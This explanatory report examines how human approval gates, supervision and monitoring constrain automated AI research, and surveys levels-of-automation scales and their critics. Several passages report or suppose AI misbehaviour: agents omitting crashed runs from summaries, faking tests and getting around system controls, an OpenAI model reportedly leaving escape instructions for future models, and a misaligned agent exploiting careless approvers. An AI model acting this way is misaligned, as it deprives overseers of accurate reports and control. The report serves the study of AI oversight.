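# Measuring how far human review constrains automated AI research

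## What does it mean for people to gate automated AI research?

Automated AI research is AI research and development in which AI systems do some or all of the work of proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and analysing results. Companies give this work to agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster.

The *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), published in November 2026, describes how AI agents and people currently divide research work. Agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas, though people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research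 tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

According to these accounts, people still direct and approve the work. How much an approval matters depends on the stage at which it happens and what would happen without it.

### One cycle of research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) splits AI research into four stages: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. More steps follow before a finding reaches anyone outside the company. For example, a team might want its company's next model to make fewer mistakes in long programming tasks.

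The team begins by choosing a question, such as whether training on longer examples would help a model that loses track of early instructions. Agents can suggest and rank ideas, but a research lead can stop any idea by refusing it staff or computing time. People still make most of these decisions. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's 2026 account of how it uses its Claude models to develop new ones, describes a project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could do. Claude agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% of the gap over 800 cumulative hours. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

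The code and the training examples come next. An agent edits its own copy of the code and opens a pull request, a proposed change to shared code that others can review before anyone merges it. If the company's rules block merging until a person approves, a reviewer can stop the team here. Anthropic also has a Claude reviewer check every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can merge, but no human takes part in that check. Some training material is too bulky for people to review this closely. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a company employee who was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models.

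The experiment uses time on a shared cluster. The company might require approval for every launch, or only for launches above some cost, or it might give each researcher a budget and require no further approval. With only a budget, an agent could start and restart many runs before its user checks on it again, and the user can still stop a run but has to notice it first.

Agents can then read the results, compare runs and write a summary. An error at this point may leave no trace in the code. If an agent leaves out the runs that crashed and reports that longer examples cut the model's mistakes by a fifth, the model has not changed, but the team now believes something false about it. A company could require a person to check the analysis before anyone bases a decision on it. That gate is easy to forget because people can read a summary and believe it without any approval step.

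If the result looks good, the team asks to change the training recipe, meaning the mix of data, the settings and the order of stages the company uses to train its models. Whoever owns the recipe can refuse. The company then trains the full-size model in a large run, and managers can withhold the computing time or halt the run partway. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose that independent auditors question researchers about their own work. The paper lists large-scale training, internal use and external deployment among the major approval points that these auditors should follow.

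A company's staff and their agents usually start working with a new model before its public release, so the model is already helping with the next cycle of research by then. If the company's only serious review comes just before release, it happens after the model has started contributing to that research. Bodkin and colleagues note that recent high-profile incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic involved models that neither company had released, and that rules triggered by public deployment do not cover such cases.

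The edits that deserve a person's attention are material changes, meaning changes to code, data, training, evaluation or safeguards that could alter what a model does or what its developers believe about it. A change's size is a poor guide to whether it is material. After a routine upgrade at Anthropic, one obscure debugging flag crashed tens of thousands of training jobs. A single piece of research, by contrast, may run to hundreds of agent sessions and many pull requests, so Bodkin and colleagues define the unit they would audit by its purpose and effect. The number of approved pull requests is therefore a bad proxy for the number of material changes that anyone approved.

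### Gates, supervision and monitoring

A human gate is a point that work cannot pass until a person approves it. Under supervision, the work goes ahead by default, but a person watching it may step in. In after-the-fact monitoring, someone looks through logs or results once the work is over. If the responsible person is ill for a week, gated work waits for approval, supervised work continues unwatched, and monitored work continues and leaves a log that someone may read later.

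Companies' own descriptions do not always distinguish between these. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work as of August 2026, under a definition in which the human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". This definition doesn't specify whether an output is held until the human approves it. As Bodkin and colleagues point out, it also doesn't require the human to understand the work, and an approver without the knowledge and time to find a fault is a gate in name only. Anthropic also tracks how often its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude in the middle of a task. That rate has fallen steadily for a year, even on the most open-ended tasks. It measures supervision, and it could fall either because Claude makes fewer mistakes or because people watch less closely.

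Monitoring has advantages where mistakes are easy to undo. Agents leave extensive logs, which Chan and colleagues think can make their work easier to audit than a person's, and a company can watch agents continuously, which employees would not accept for themselves. If the logs reveal a bad merge, the team can reverse it within hours. A flaw in a trained model is harder to remove, since fixing it may mean training the model again. The case for a gate is therefore strongest just before a recipe change enters a large run and just before a new model starts work inside the company.

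To find out where a company has gates, an outsider could start with what Chan and colleagues call a permission list, which states what actions AI systems may take and what level of human approval, if any, each one needs. They count it among the easiest oversight measures for a company to start with. The list would show what approval is required, but a reviewer could meet those requirements by approving everything unread.

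### Slowing the work and stopping bad changes

Human review can constrain AI research in two senses, and either can hold without the other. It can slow the work, because changes wait for a reviewer, or it can stop bad changes, because the reviewer finds the faults and rejects them.

Suppose the team's agents finish a recipe change on Monday, and the cluster will be free for the large run on Thursday. The new training data mistakenly include some of the questions the company uses to test its models, which would make the finished model look better than it is. A reviewer reads the change on Tuesday, spots the overlap and refuses it. The agents remove the questions on Wednesday, so the gate has stopped a serious fault without delaying the run. Now suppose instead that the reviewer is away until Friday, comes back to forty requests and approves them all before lunch. The run then starts a day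 late with the test questions still in the data.

Anthropic's experience hints that human review can slow work without catching every bug. The company describes human code review as a new bottleneck because its staff and their agents now produce so much more code. It also ran its automated reviewer over past changes and found that the tool would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai before they reached users. Those bugs had passed whatever checks were in place at the time. However, they may predate the bottleneck, and Anthropic does not report how many bugs its human reviewers did catch.

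Human review can slow research down or catch bad changes, and which of these matters depends on what one is worried about. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast for governments and safety researchers has reason to value the delay, even if the review catches nothing. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole, so a review queue can hold back an entire company. This delay is easily lost, however, because the company wants to shorten the queue and can do so by reviewing less or by automating the review. Someone who worries about careless or sabotaged changes gains little from delay and needs reviewers who catch those changes.

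### What is at stake

Faster AI research would give models useful abilities sooner, but also dangerous ones, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. AISI warns that AI could then advance faster than people can measure what models can do, assess the risks and test safeguards. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says that progress has already outpaced several risk management practices and that risks now emerge while models are still being developed.

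Safety research might speed up as well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude-based agents work on ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour and tested it. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours. The experiment covered failures that researchers can already measure with public benchmarks. Chan and colleagues suspect that safety is generally harder to measure than capability, in which case automation would speed up safety research less than capability research.

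A fault in one model can also carry over into later models, because each generation shapes the next more as AI systems do more of the work. Anthropic raises the possibility that today's rare cases of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, could compound as models build their successors. Bodkin and colleagues add that developers may be unable to detect a flaw once it has spread into a trained model. In one early sign, an OpenAI model reportedly left instructions during a cybersecurity test for how future models could escape the company's containment, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The location and contents of the notes remain unclear.

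The end point of this process is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor without needing human help, and that successor does the same. A company could still keep human gates at that stage, but they would delay work that the AI could do without people. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI has acknowledged that it does not yet know how to reach recursive self-improvement safely.

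Well before then, people may lose their grasp of the work they approve. One Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Chan and colleagues define oversight as both understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, so a reviewer who can still approve work but no longer understands it does not meet their definition.

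### The doubters

Toner and colleagues report that some observers see no feedback loop in using AI for AI research. These observers consider it a mundane extension of existing software tools, much like the move from machine code to modern programming languages or from paper to spreadsheets. They could be right for several reasons. AI might automate coding and experiments but not the invention of new research programmes, so that people remain the bottleneck and stay closely involved. Each advance might create new kinds of work that only people can do. Or AI might take over more of the research while the returns shrink, and capabilities would level off. In the opposing view, automation compounds until it multiplies researchers' output a thousandfold, while human involvement drops towards zero.

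The workshop found that the matter would be hard to settle in advance with evidence. If a model fumbles with a mouse and keyboard, one side attributes this to limited general intelligence and the other to clumsy software around the model that will soon be fixed. Newer results are consistent with both views. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether recent models could discover a training technique as good as one from a human-written paper that the models had never seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gains. The gap between this and the 97% on Anthropic's chosen problem is a reason not to generalise from either number. On the overall pace, Fist and colleagues found in August 2026 that Anthropic's own benchmarking put its newest models on a steeper trend, while independent benchmarking by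 the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up.

The comparison with programming languages is weakest when applied to review. Programmers seldom read the machine code a compiler produces, because compilers rarely get it wrong. Agents are less reliable. Bodkin and colleagues cite cases of agents leaving work incomplete, faking tests and getting around system controls. Even if the doubters are right about the pace of progress, an agent's faulty change to a safety test can still mislead everyone who relies on the test.

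Despite their differences, the workshop's participants broadly agreed that the extreme scenarios were possible and warranted preparation now. Toner and colleagues list signs worth collecting from inside companies, including how often humans review AI systems' work or intervene in it. A single frequency would combine approvals that the work had to wait for with interventions by someone who happened to be watching.

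## How do levels-of-automation scales divide work between people and machines?

Long before AI agents existed, engineers had to distinguish work that can't continue until a person acts from work that a person only monitors. They usually do this with a levels-of-automation scale, which ranks ways to share a task between a person and a machine. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts a company's own AI agents by risk, traces these scales from a 1978 report on undersea robots, through a refinement in 2000 and the driving levels that carmakers use, to a recent scale for AI agents.

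### Ten levels for an undersea robot

In the 1970s divers were reaching the depths at which they could work safely, and nobody could build a robot that would do one-off jobs on the seabed alone. The practical choice was a remote-controlled vehicle with a mechanical arm and a computer that handled part of the work. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people could operate such vehicles, and ranked the ways of dividing decisions between operator and computer in ten levels. In the shorter wording that Sheridan and two co-authors gave the scale in 2000, they run roughly as follows:

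1. The computer offers no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer sets out all the options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always tells the person.
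8. The computer acts, and tells the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts, and tells the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

The operator has less control over whether the machine acts at each step from level 5 to level 7. Suppose a robot arm has to take a nut off a bolt while the operator is away. Level 5 is a human gate, so the arm waits for the operator's approval. Level 6 is supervision with a deadline. The computer announces its plan and the arm starts turning if the operator doesn't veto it in time, so the operator's absence has the same effect as consent. Level 7 is after-the-fact monitoring, where the arm removes the nut and the computer tells the operator afterwards.

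At level 6, a person's control depends on how long they have to veto the computer's action. In the 1978 wording, the computer told the person in plenty of time to stop it, but in the 2000 wording, the person has only a restricted time to veto. Level 6 includes both systems that allow a day for a veto and systems that allow three seconds.

Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the machine tells the person after it acts. This matters little when the task is removing a nut from a bolt, because the person can see that the nut is off, but it matters more when an agent leaves crashed runs out of its summary.

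### Separate levels for four kinds of work

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. Each function has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic, because a single level for the whole job wouldn't show which parts the computer has taken over.

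Two imaginary undersea vehicles could both be called half automated, even though they automate different parts of the work. On the first, software scans the seabed with sonar and picks out objects that look like wreckage, and the operator then decides what to recover and moves the arm by hand. On the second, the operator studies the video, chooses a bolt and presses a button, and the arm removes the nut on its own. The first operator may never learn of wreckage that the software missed, while the second may not notice the arm gripping too hard.

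Parasuraman and colleagues wanted to give designers an objective basis for choosing what to automate and how far. A designer picks provisional levels of automation and considers how they would affect the person's performance, including workload, awareness of the situation and practised skill. The designer then considers how reliable the machine is and how much harm a wrong action would do. Human performance comes first because automation changes people's work as well as reducing it. For example, a researcher who moves from running experiments to approving them has a different job and might be worse at it.

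The split also shows that although the person at level 5 still decides whether to approve the computer's proposal, they may be judging it on information that the computer chose and interpreted.

### Six levels for cars

The best-known scale, which covers cars, comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard also known as J3016. SAE, an association of engineers, first issued it in 2014. The standard defines the driving task as steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what happens there. The definition excludes choosing the destination and when to travel.

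| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over after a failure | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: conditional | System | System | A person who stays ready | Limited |
| 4: high | System | System | System | Limited |
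| 5: full | System | System | System | Any that a driver could manage |

At level 3, the person no longer has to supervise the driving, as they do at level 2, but must be ready to take over. A level 3 system might drive through a traffic jam on a motorway until it reaches a crash scene it cannot handle. It then prompts the person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds. If the person doesn't respond, the car may stop in its lane.

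At level 4, nobody has to be ready to take over the driving. A driverless taxi that develops a fault in a city centre can switch on its hazard lights, pull onto the shoulder and call for help. SAE International calls this stable stop a minimal risk condition. Its standard also allows manufacturers to prevent the people inside from taking over when blocking them would reduce the risk of a crash.

The last column of the table covers the operational design domain, SAE's term for the conditions in which a system is meant to work. One level 4 system might operate only on a single company campus, while another might operate across a whole city centre. To tell what a system can do alone, you therefore need to know both its level and the conditions it is designed for.

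SAE assigns levels by design, so a level 2 label means that the driver is supposed to watch the road but is no evidence that the driver does. Someone who neglects the road while cruise control manages the speed still has the role of driver. The manufacturer determines the level, which according to the standard cannot be assigned from observation alone. The levels apply to features rather than whole cars, so a car can pass through several of them in one trip.

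### The user's role with an AI agent

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, bases its scale on what is left for the user to do. Its running example is a request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the research while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request. At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The user and the agent work in parallel from a plan that the user can edit, and the user can take over any of the agent's tasks. At level 3 the agent leads and the user is a consultant, who answers its questions about which literature to explore. The user can pause the agent or ask for changes, but may be unable to take over.

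At level 4, the user is an approver. The agent displays its plan without asking for comments, and involves the user only when it gets stuck, needs a password or needs approval for a consequential action. At level 5, the agent makes every decision, and the user is an observer with activity logs and an emergency off-switch.

The role names can be confusing because other scales apply them to the machine. In the scale by Feng and colleagues, a "consultant" is a person advising an AI that has a good deal of independence. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, also sets out a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues in which level 2 is "AI as a consultant", a system with little independence that helps only when a person calls on it.

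Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a choice that developers make, separate from how capable the agent is. A developer could use the same model and tools to build an agent at any of the five levels. A simple agent that runs calculations in the background all day has more autonomy than a very capable one that must consult its user before every action.

At level 4, users who have stopped paying attention may approve actions carelessly, and Feng and colleagues say they do not know how to prevent this. An agent whose aims conflict with the user's could exploit this carelessness by gradually getting riskier actions approved. The agent also has to recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval, which can be hard.

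To make the levels useful to outsiders, Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", evidence that it behaves at a particular level and no higher. An outside body, such as AISI or the non-profit evaluator METR, would run private tests before issuing the certificate. New tools or a new environment could invalidate the certificate, requiring the developer to renew it. An AI company that keeps giving its research agents new models and tools would have to renew its certificates often, although minor updates could go through a quicker check.

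The tests might be what Feng and colleagues call assisted evaluations. The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help, and counts as level 5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it falls short, a standby user starts by approving or rejecting its actions, then gives advice, and becomes more involved each round until the agent succeeds. The agent's level depends on the least involvement it needs to succeed. This could expose a false gate, because an agent that asks for approval but carries on when nobody answers could pass the first round and count as level 5.

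Scientists have made similar scales for automated laboratories. Takahashi (2024), in *科学AIの自律性レベル* ("Autonomy levels of scientific AI"), proposes seven levels for experimental science, inspired by the driving levels. Le Houx (2026), in *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments*, adapts them to large shared facilities, where visiting scientists may have only two to four days with an instrument. At Le Houx's level 4, an agent manages the strategy across many samples, and a person can veto significant departures from the plan. At level 5, the agent forms hypotheses, tests them and revises its models on its own. Epoch AI has a scale for AI research.

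### Grading one experiment

The team in the earlier example wants its company's next model to make fewer mistakes in long programming tasks. Its agent reads the logs of past runs, proposes training a small model on longer examples and writes the code. It then posts a half-page summary and cannot use the cluster until someone clicks an approve button. A researcher reads the summary and approves. Overnight the agent launches twenty runs, restarts some that crash, abandons others, compares the rest and writes up the results for the morning.

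On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the launch is at level 5 because the agent needed human approval. Overnight, the agent restarted runs without asking and reported this afterwards, which is level 7. If it also chose to leave the abandoned runs out of the write-up, that part of the work is at level 9. The company could truthfully describe the experiment as level 5 by grading only the launch.

Under Parasuraman and colleagues' four functions, deciding whether to launch is again at level 5, but gathering information, analysing it and carrying out the decision are all close to fully automatic. The researcher saw a half-page summary that the agent wrote about logs it had picked. If the agent misread one of those logs, the researcher would find out only by opening it. The company could make the analysis less automated without adding any approvals, for example by having the researcher study the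 logs before seeing the agent's summary.

The driving levels apply only by analogy. The agent does the whole task once it starts, so the grade depends on who deals with failures. If a researcher must watch the runs all night, the arrangement resembles level 2. If someone only has to respond when the agent raises an alarm, it is level 3. If the agent can halt a failing run and save the results by itself, it is level 4. The arrangement cannot be level 5, because the agent works only on this cluster and within this budget. The click does not affect the grade, because it corresponds to switching the system on, which a person can do in a car at any level from 1 to 5.

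On Feng and colleagues' scale, the researcher is an approver, so the agent is at level 4. The agent would drop to level 3 if it asked the researcher which past runs deserved attention, and to level 2 if the researcher could rewrite the plan and take over some of the runs.

| Scale | Grade | What settles the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 5 of 10 for the launch, 7 or 9 for choices made overnight | Whether the agent must wait, and what it reports |
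| Parasuraman and colleagues | 5 for deciding, close to fully automatic for the rest | Which function one looks at |
| SAE International, by analogy | 2, 3 or 4, on a scale from 0 to 5 | Who handles failures |
| Feng and colleagues | 4 of 5 | What role the user has |

Critics object to ranking automation in levels at all, and the scales are also inconsistent with one another. The approval puts the experiment halfway up Sheridan and Verplank's scale and one step from the top of the scale for AI agents, but does not affect its level on the driving scale. "Level 5" can mean that a person must approve each action, as on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, or that no person is needed, as on the driving scale.

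The scales diverge further if the button is changed so that runs start automatically unless someone objects within ten minutes. The launch rises from 5 to 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and runs no longer need the team's approval. The grade on the driving scale stays the same. The new arrangement doesn't clearly fit any of Feng and colleagues' levels, because their approver has to sign off and their observer can only switch the agent off.

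If instead the button is unchanged but the researcher clicks it after two seconds without reading the summary, the grades on all four scales stay the same.

### What the scales were made for

The scales don't account for that hurried click because they were developed to help people design systems. Sheridan and Verplank were helping engineers design remote-controlled vehicles, and Parasuraman and colleagues offered designers a way to choose which functions to automate. Designers need to know how a system should divide work between people and machines. They can test separately, in experiments with real operators, how well people do their part.

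SAE International wrote its levels of driving automation to clarify the driver's role, help lawmakers decide which vehicles a rule covers, provide a framework for technical specifications and give people a stable shorthand. The US Department of Transportation has adopted the levels, according to the standards body ANSI (2018). SAE describes them as "descriptive and informative, rather than normative", and the standard imposes no requirements on any system. A regulator can use the levels to specify that a rule covers level 3 cars, but needs other grounds to justify the rule.

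Feng and colleagues also had design in mind, and they meant other developers and auditors to use their certificates to learn how an agent behaves. A certificate sets a limit on an agent's autonomy, but an autonomy case shows only that the agent stays within it. A separate safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, is needed to show that the limit is low enough to be safe.

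None of these four scales was designed to limit risk. Among the laboratory scales, Le Houx's comes closer. Le Houx calls for a safety case before any agent reaches level 4 and describes level 5 as an unacceptable operational risk for shared national facilities. But this judgement is based on the cost of failure at an expensive instrument and on how much visiting scientists' experiments vary, and neither applies to a computing cluster.

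Others have since used the levels to manage risk. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts the five user roles and requires stricter governance as autonomy rises. But Feng and colleagues give a reason not to rely on the level alone. In a safety test of whether an agent can earn money by itself, a level 5 agent might succeed while a level 4 agent fails because it stops to ask for approval. The level 4 agent would look safer, but if one simple approval from a user would let it succeed, the two agents pose similar risks.

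## What have critics found wrong with levels of automation?

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, produced the early levels-of-automation scales and have also been among their harshest critics. Their objections matter for AI research because a company or regulator could use such a scale to set limits, for example by allowing no agent above level 4, and faults in the scale would then carry over to those limits.

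### Automation changes the work that remains

Before there were levels of automation, engineers divided jobs using lists of what people and machines each do better, called MABA-MABA lists ("men are better at, machines are better at"). Dekker and Woods (2002) argue in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* that such methods assume a machine can replace a person in one part of a job without changing the rest. In their view, automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so an account of who does what misses its main effects. They would rather designers asked how to make people and machines get along.

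The objection also applies to levels, which record who does what in finer steps. Suppose a researcher used to read the logs of past runs before choosing the next experiment, and an agent now reads them and writes a summary. This changes the task of choosing the experiment, even though on paper the researcher has only lost one task and kept another. The researcher now has to judge a summary, and guess what it leaves out, without the familiarity that came from reading the logs.

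Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018) make a similar complaint about military buyers in *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*. They write that buyers expect automation to need fewer people, less training and less correction of errors, but that in practice operators take on the extra job of monitoring the machine.

Defenders of levels can answer that they never denied this, since Parasuraman and colleagues had built such changes into their method two years earlier. This is a good answer for a designer who follows the whole method, but it is less useful to an outsider who sees only the final number, because the launch decision stays at level 5 no matter how little the researcher still knows about the logs.

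### The case for dropping levels

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, found that military engineers were using levels as a development plan. Its report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) has a section titled "Defining Levels of Autonomy is Not Useful". The armed services had spent a good deal of time and money on defining autonomy and on roadmaps that set a level as a milestone. The board thought these roadmaps led engineers to add computer functions instead of looking for the best combination of human and machine abilities. The resulting systems were brittle, needed extra staff to fill the gaps, and could not easily switch to a new mission.

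The board blamed a misreading of Sheridan's work. People took the levels to mean that an operator hands a complete task to the computer, that a vehicle operates at a single level, and that each level is harder to build than the one below. But a mission involves many functions, some running at the same time, and the division of work between person and computer can differ by function and change during the mission. For example, the overnight experiment described earlier had a launch at level 5 and restarts at level 7 within a few hours.

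In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning cited a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on how pilots use automation. Several airlines' policies at first defined levels of automation as a strict hierarchy. But pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off independently, so the combinations don't fit a hierarchy. After experience with these policies, the airlines rewrote them to let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation.

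Oil drillers found levels of automation even less useful. A technical group of the Society of Petroleum Engineers had discussed them over five or six meetings. At a workshop in 2014, a speaker asked whether anyone in the room found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. Jamieson, who was there, was so surprised that he stood up to check that he had understood.

In slides on its findings, the Defense Science Board advised the department to "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy". It instead proposed a framework in which designers consider how the work divides among people at different ranks of command, how that division changes over a mission, and what they give up for each gain in autonomy. This framework prompts discussion during design, but it does not produce a number to compare with a limit.

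The board itself partly defends the scale. It describes Sheridan's levels as a vocabulary for the state of interaction at a given moment, and objects to people turning that vocabulary into milestones. On this view, an engineer can still say that a launch is at level 5. A rule that triggers new safeguards at level 6 is closer to what the board objected to, because it again treats the level as a property of the whole system.

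### Autonomy as more than one quantity

In *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (2013), Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues took up the board's findings and argued that a single scale could not work even if people read it correctly. "Autonomy" can mean self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage without help, or self-directedness, its freedom from outside control, and a machine can have a lot of one and little of the other.

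NASA's early Mars rovers could do more on their own than their managers allowed. Because a mistake would have been so serious, a large team of engineers directed them closely. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite error, over-trust, is letting a machine act freely in a situation it cannot handle. A middling score for "autonomy" could describe either case, even though the remedy for one would make the other worse.

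Critics also say that the levels are not consistently ordinal, meaning it is not always clear which of two actions ranks higher. Autonomy also depends on the setting. A household thermostat works well on its own in a house but would fail as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. Even a capable machine that is free to act can cause trouble if the people around it cannot tell what it is doing or predict what it will do next.

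Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to another assumption, that people must lose control as machines do more. He argues that a good design can combine high automation with high human control. For example, an agent might do all the work on an experiment but record each step so that a researcher can quickly check and undo it. A scale that runs from "the person does everything" to "the computer does everything" cannot represent this arrangement.

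A scale can avoid part of this objection by measuring only one of the two quantities. Feng and colleagues separate an agent's autonomy from its capability, so their scale measures something close to self-directedness. Their levels, however, don't show whether the agent is good enough for the freedom it has. To judge the risk, a company would need to know that and whether its staff can follow what the agent does.

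### What a driving level leaves out

Even a careful standard can have levels that omit a lot. The SAE driving standard, for example, treats a system's operating conditions separately from its level, so anyone who quotes only the level leaves those conditions out.

The number also gives a poor idea of the work left to the driver. David Kaber, a human factors engineer, reworked the SAE levels in a 2018 article that opened a debate on levels in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. He thought level 3, where the driver must stay ready to take over, should involve more human work than SAE describes, particularly in navigating, monitoring the surroundings and watching the system, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*.

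Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, explains how drivers can become less ready to take over from automation. Car makers first automate responses to frequent, minor hazards and leave the rare, severe ones to the driver. With less practice on minor hazards, the driver may get worse at handling moderate ones before engineers have automated those too. The car's level of automation could stay the same while its driver became a worse backup. Kaber notes that the SAE levels do not address this kind of safety issue.

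Jamieson and Skraaning question what the standard counts as automation, because the 2016 edition left out emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, which act on a car's speed and steering. They also see the levels as a simplification that interested parties negotiated, and doubt that it can support specifications and regulation.

There is only modest evidence that clearer labels help drivers understand their role. *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types* (Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues, 2018) used a consumer survey to compare the six SAE levels with categories written for the public, and found that the new categories had mixed benefits. If better wording does not reliably help drivers understand what they have to do, a company should not expect the words "human approves" to determine what its reviewers do.

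### Do levels predict how well people perform?

The objections so far concern what a level means. Even a loosely defined scale could still be useful if people reliably did worse at higher levels, because limiting the level would then protect the quality of their work.

The best evidence that this happens is a 2014 meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), a reply by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, later defended it. Three of the meta-analysis's four authors also worked on the reply. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which combines levels with the four functions that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished. A system has a higher degree of automation if the machine does more of one function, or if it takes on a later function, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information.

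The meta-analysis covered 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment the researchers ranked the set-ups by degree of automation, then by how well people did with them, and counted set-ups as tied if the difference was not statistically significant. They then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical). The averages were as follows:

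| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was therefore associated with better results in routine operation and worse results after a breakdown. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance. The experiments also disagreed a good deal, and two of the 11 that measured awareness found that it improved with automation.

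The effect looked much stronger in six experiments that compared automating the analysis with automating the choice of action. The correlations were +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down. The researchers think that people who choose actions themselves understand the situation better, and recommend keeping them involved in the choice where breakdowns are a serious concern. However, the −0.90 is weak evidence because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown.

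Jamieson and Skraaning objected mainly to the choice of participants. Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students, who can learn a laboratory task in a few hours. When they put the results of the other four beside those of their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators, most of the correlations were zero and the rest pointed in different directions. They accept that levels may predict performance in simple work. Their talk from the same year, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018), lists simulator studies going back to 1997 among their reasons for losing faith in levels of automation.

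According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber shared some of these doubts, acknowledging that experiments produce conflicting results and that many laboratory tasks are artificial. He still thought levels were worth keeping because designers find them useful and researchers have nothing better to offer. He also pointed to SAE's adoption of levels as a sign of their usefulness. He proposed adding to each level a description of how people perform, how hard they work and how much they notice, both in normal operation and when something goes wrong. *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (Wickens, 2017) agreed that the model could be improved by simplifying some parts and elaborating others.

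Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the lack of a substitute is no reason to trust a model that predicts badly, and that decades of refinement had not made it predict well. Sheridan, who had helped to invent the levels, took neither side. He wrote that a science of dividing work between people and machines "may be an unachievable objective" and that design would still depend mostly on experience, art, and trial and error. Kaber later recommended the original levels only for an early sketch of who could do what, and other methods for the detailed design, testing and operation that follow.

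*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports a test of the lumberjack effect with experts. Licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. A computer system gave them varying amounts of help with the procedures, starting from none. The crews' awareness of the situation improved as automation increased, the opposite of the prediction. Neither their workload nor their performance when something failed changed as predicted.

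Wickens and colleagues welcomed a study of real operators but denied that it tested their claim. In the simulator, a valve in the plant failed while the system that helped the crews kept working. A better system could be expected to help people deal with a broken valve, but the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the system itself breaks down or gives bad advice. They also objected that the study measured awareness by asking operators how important various readings were, since an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.

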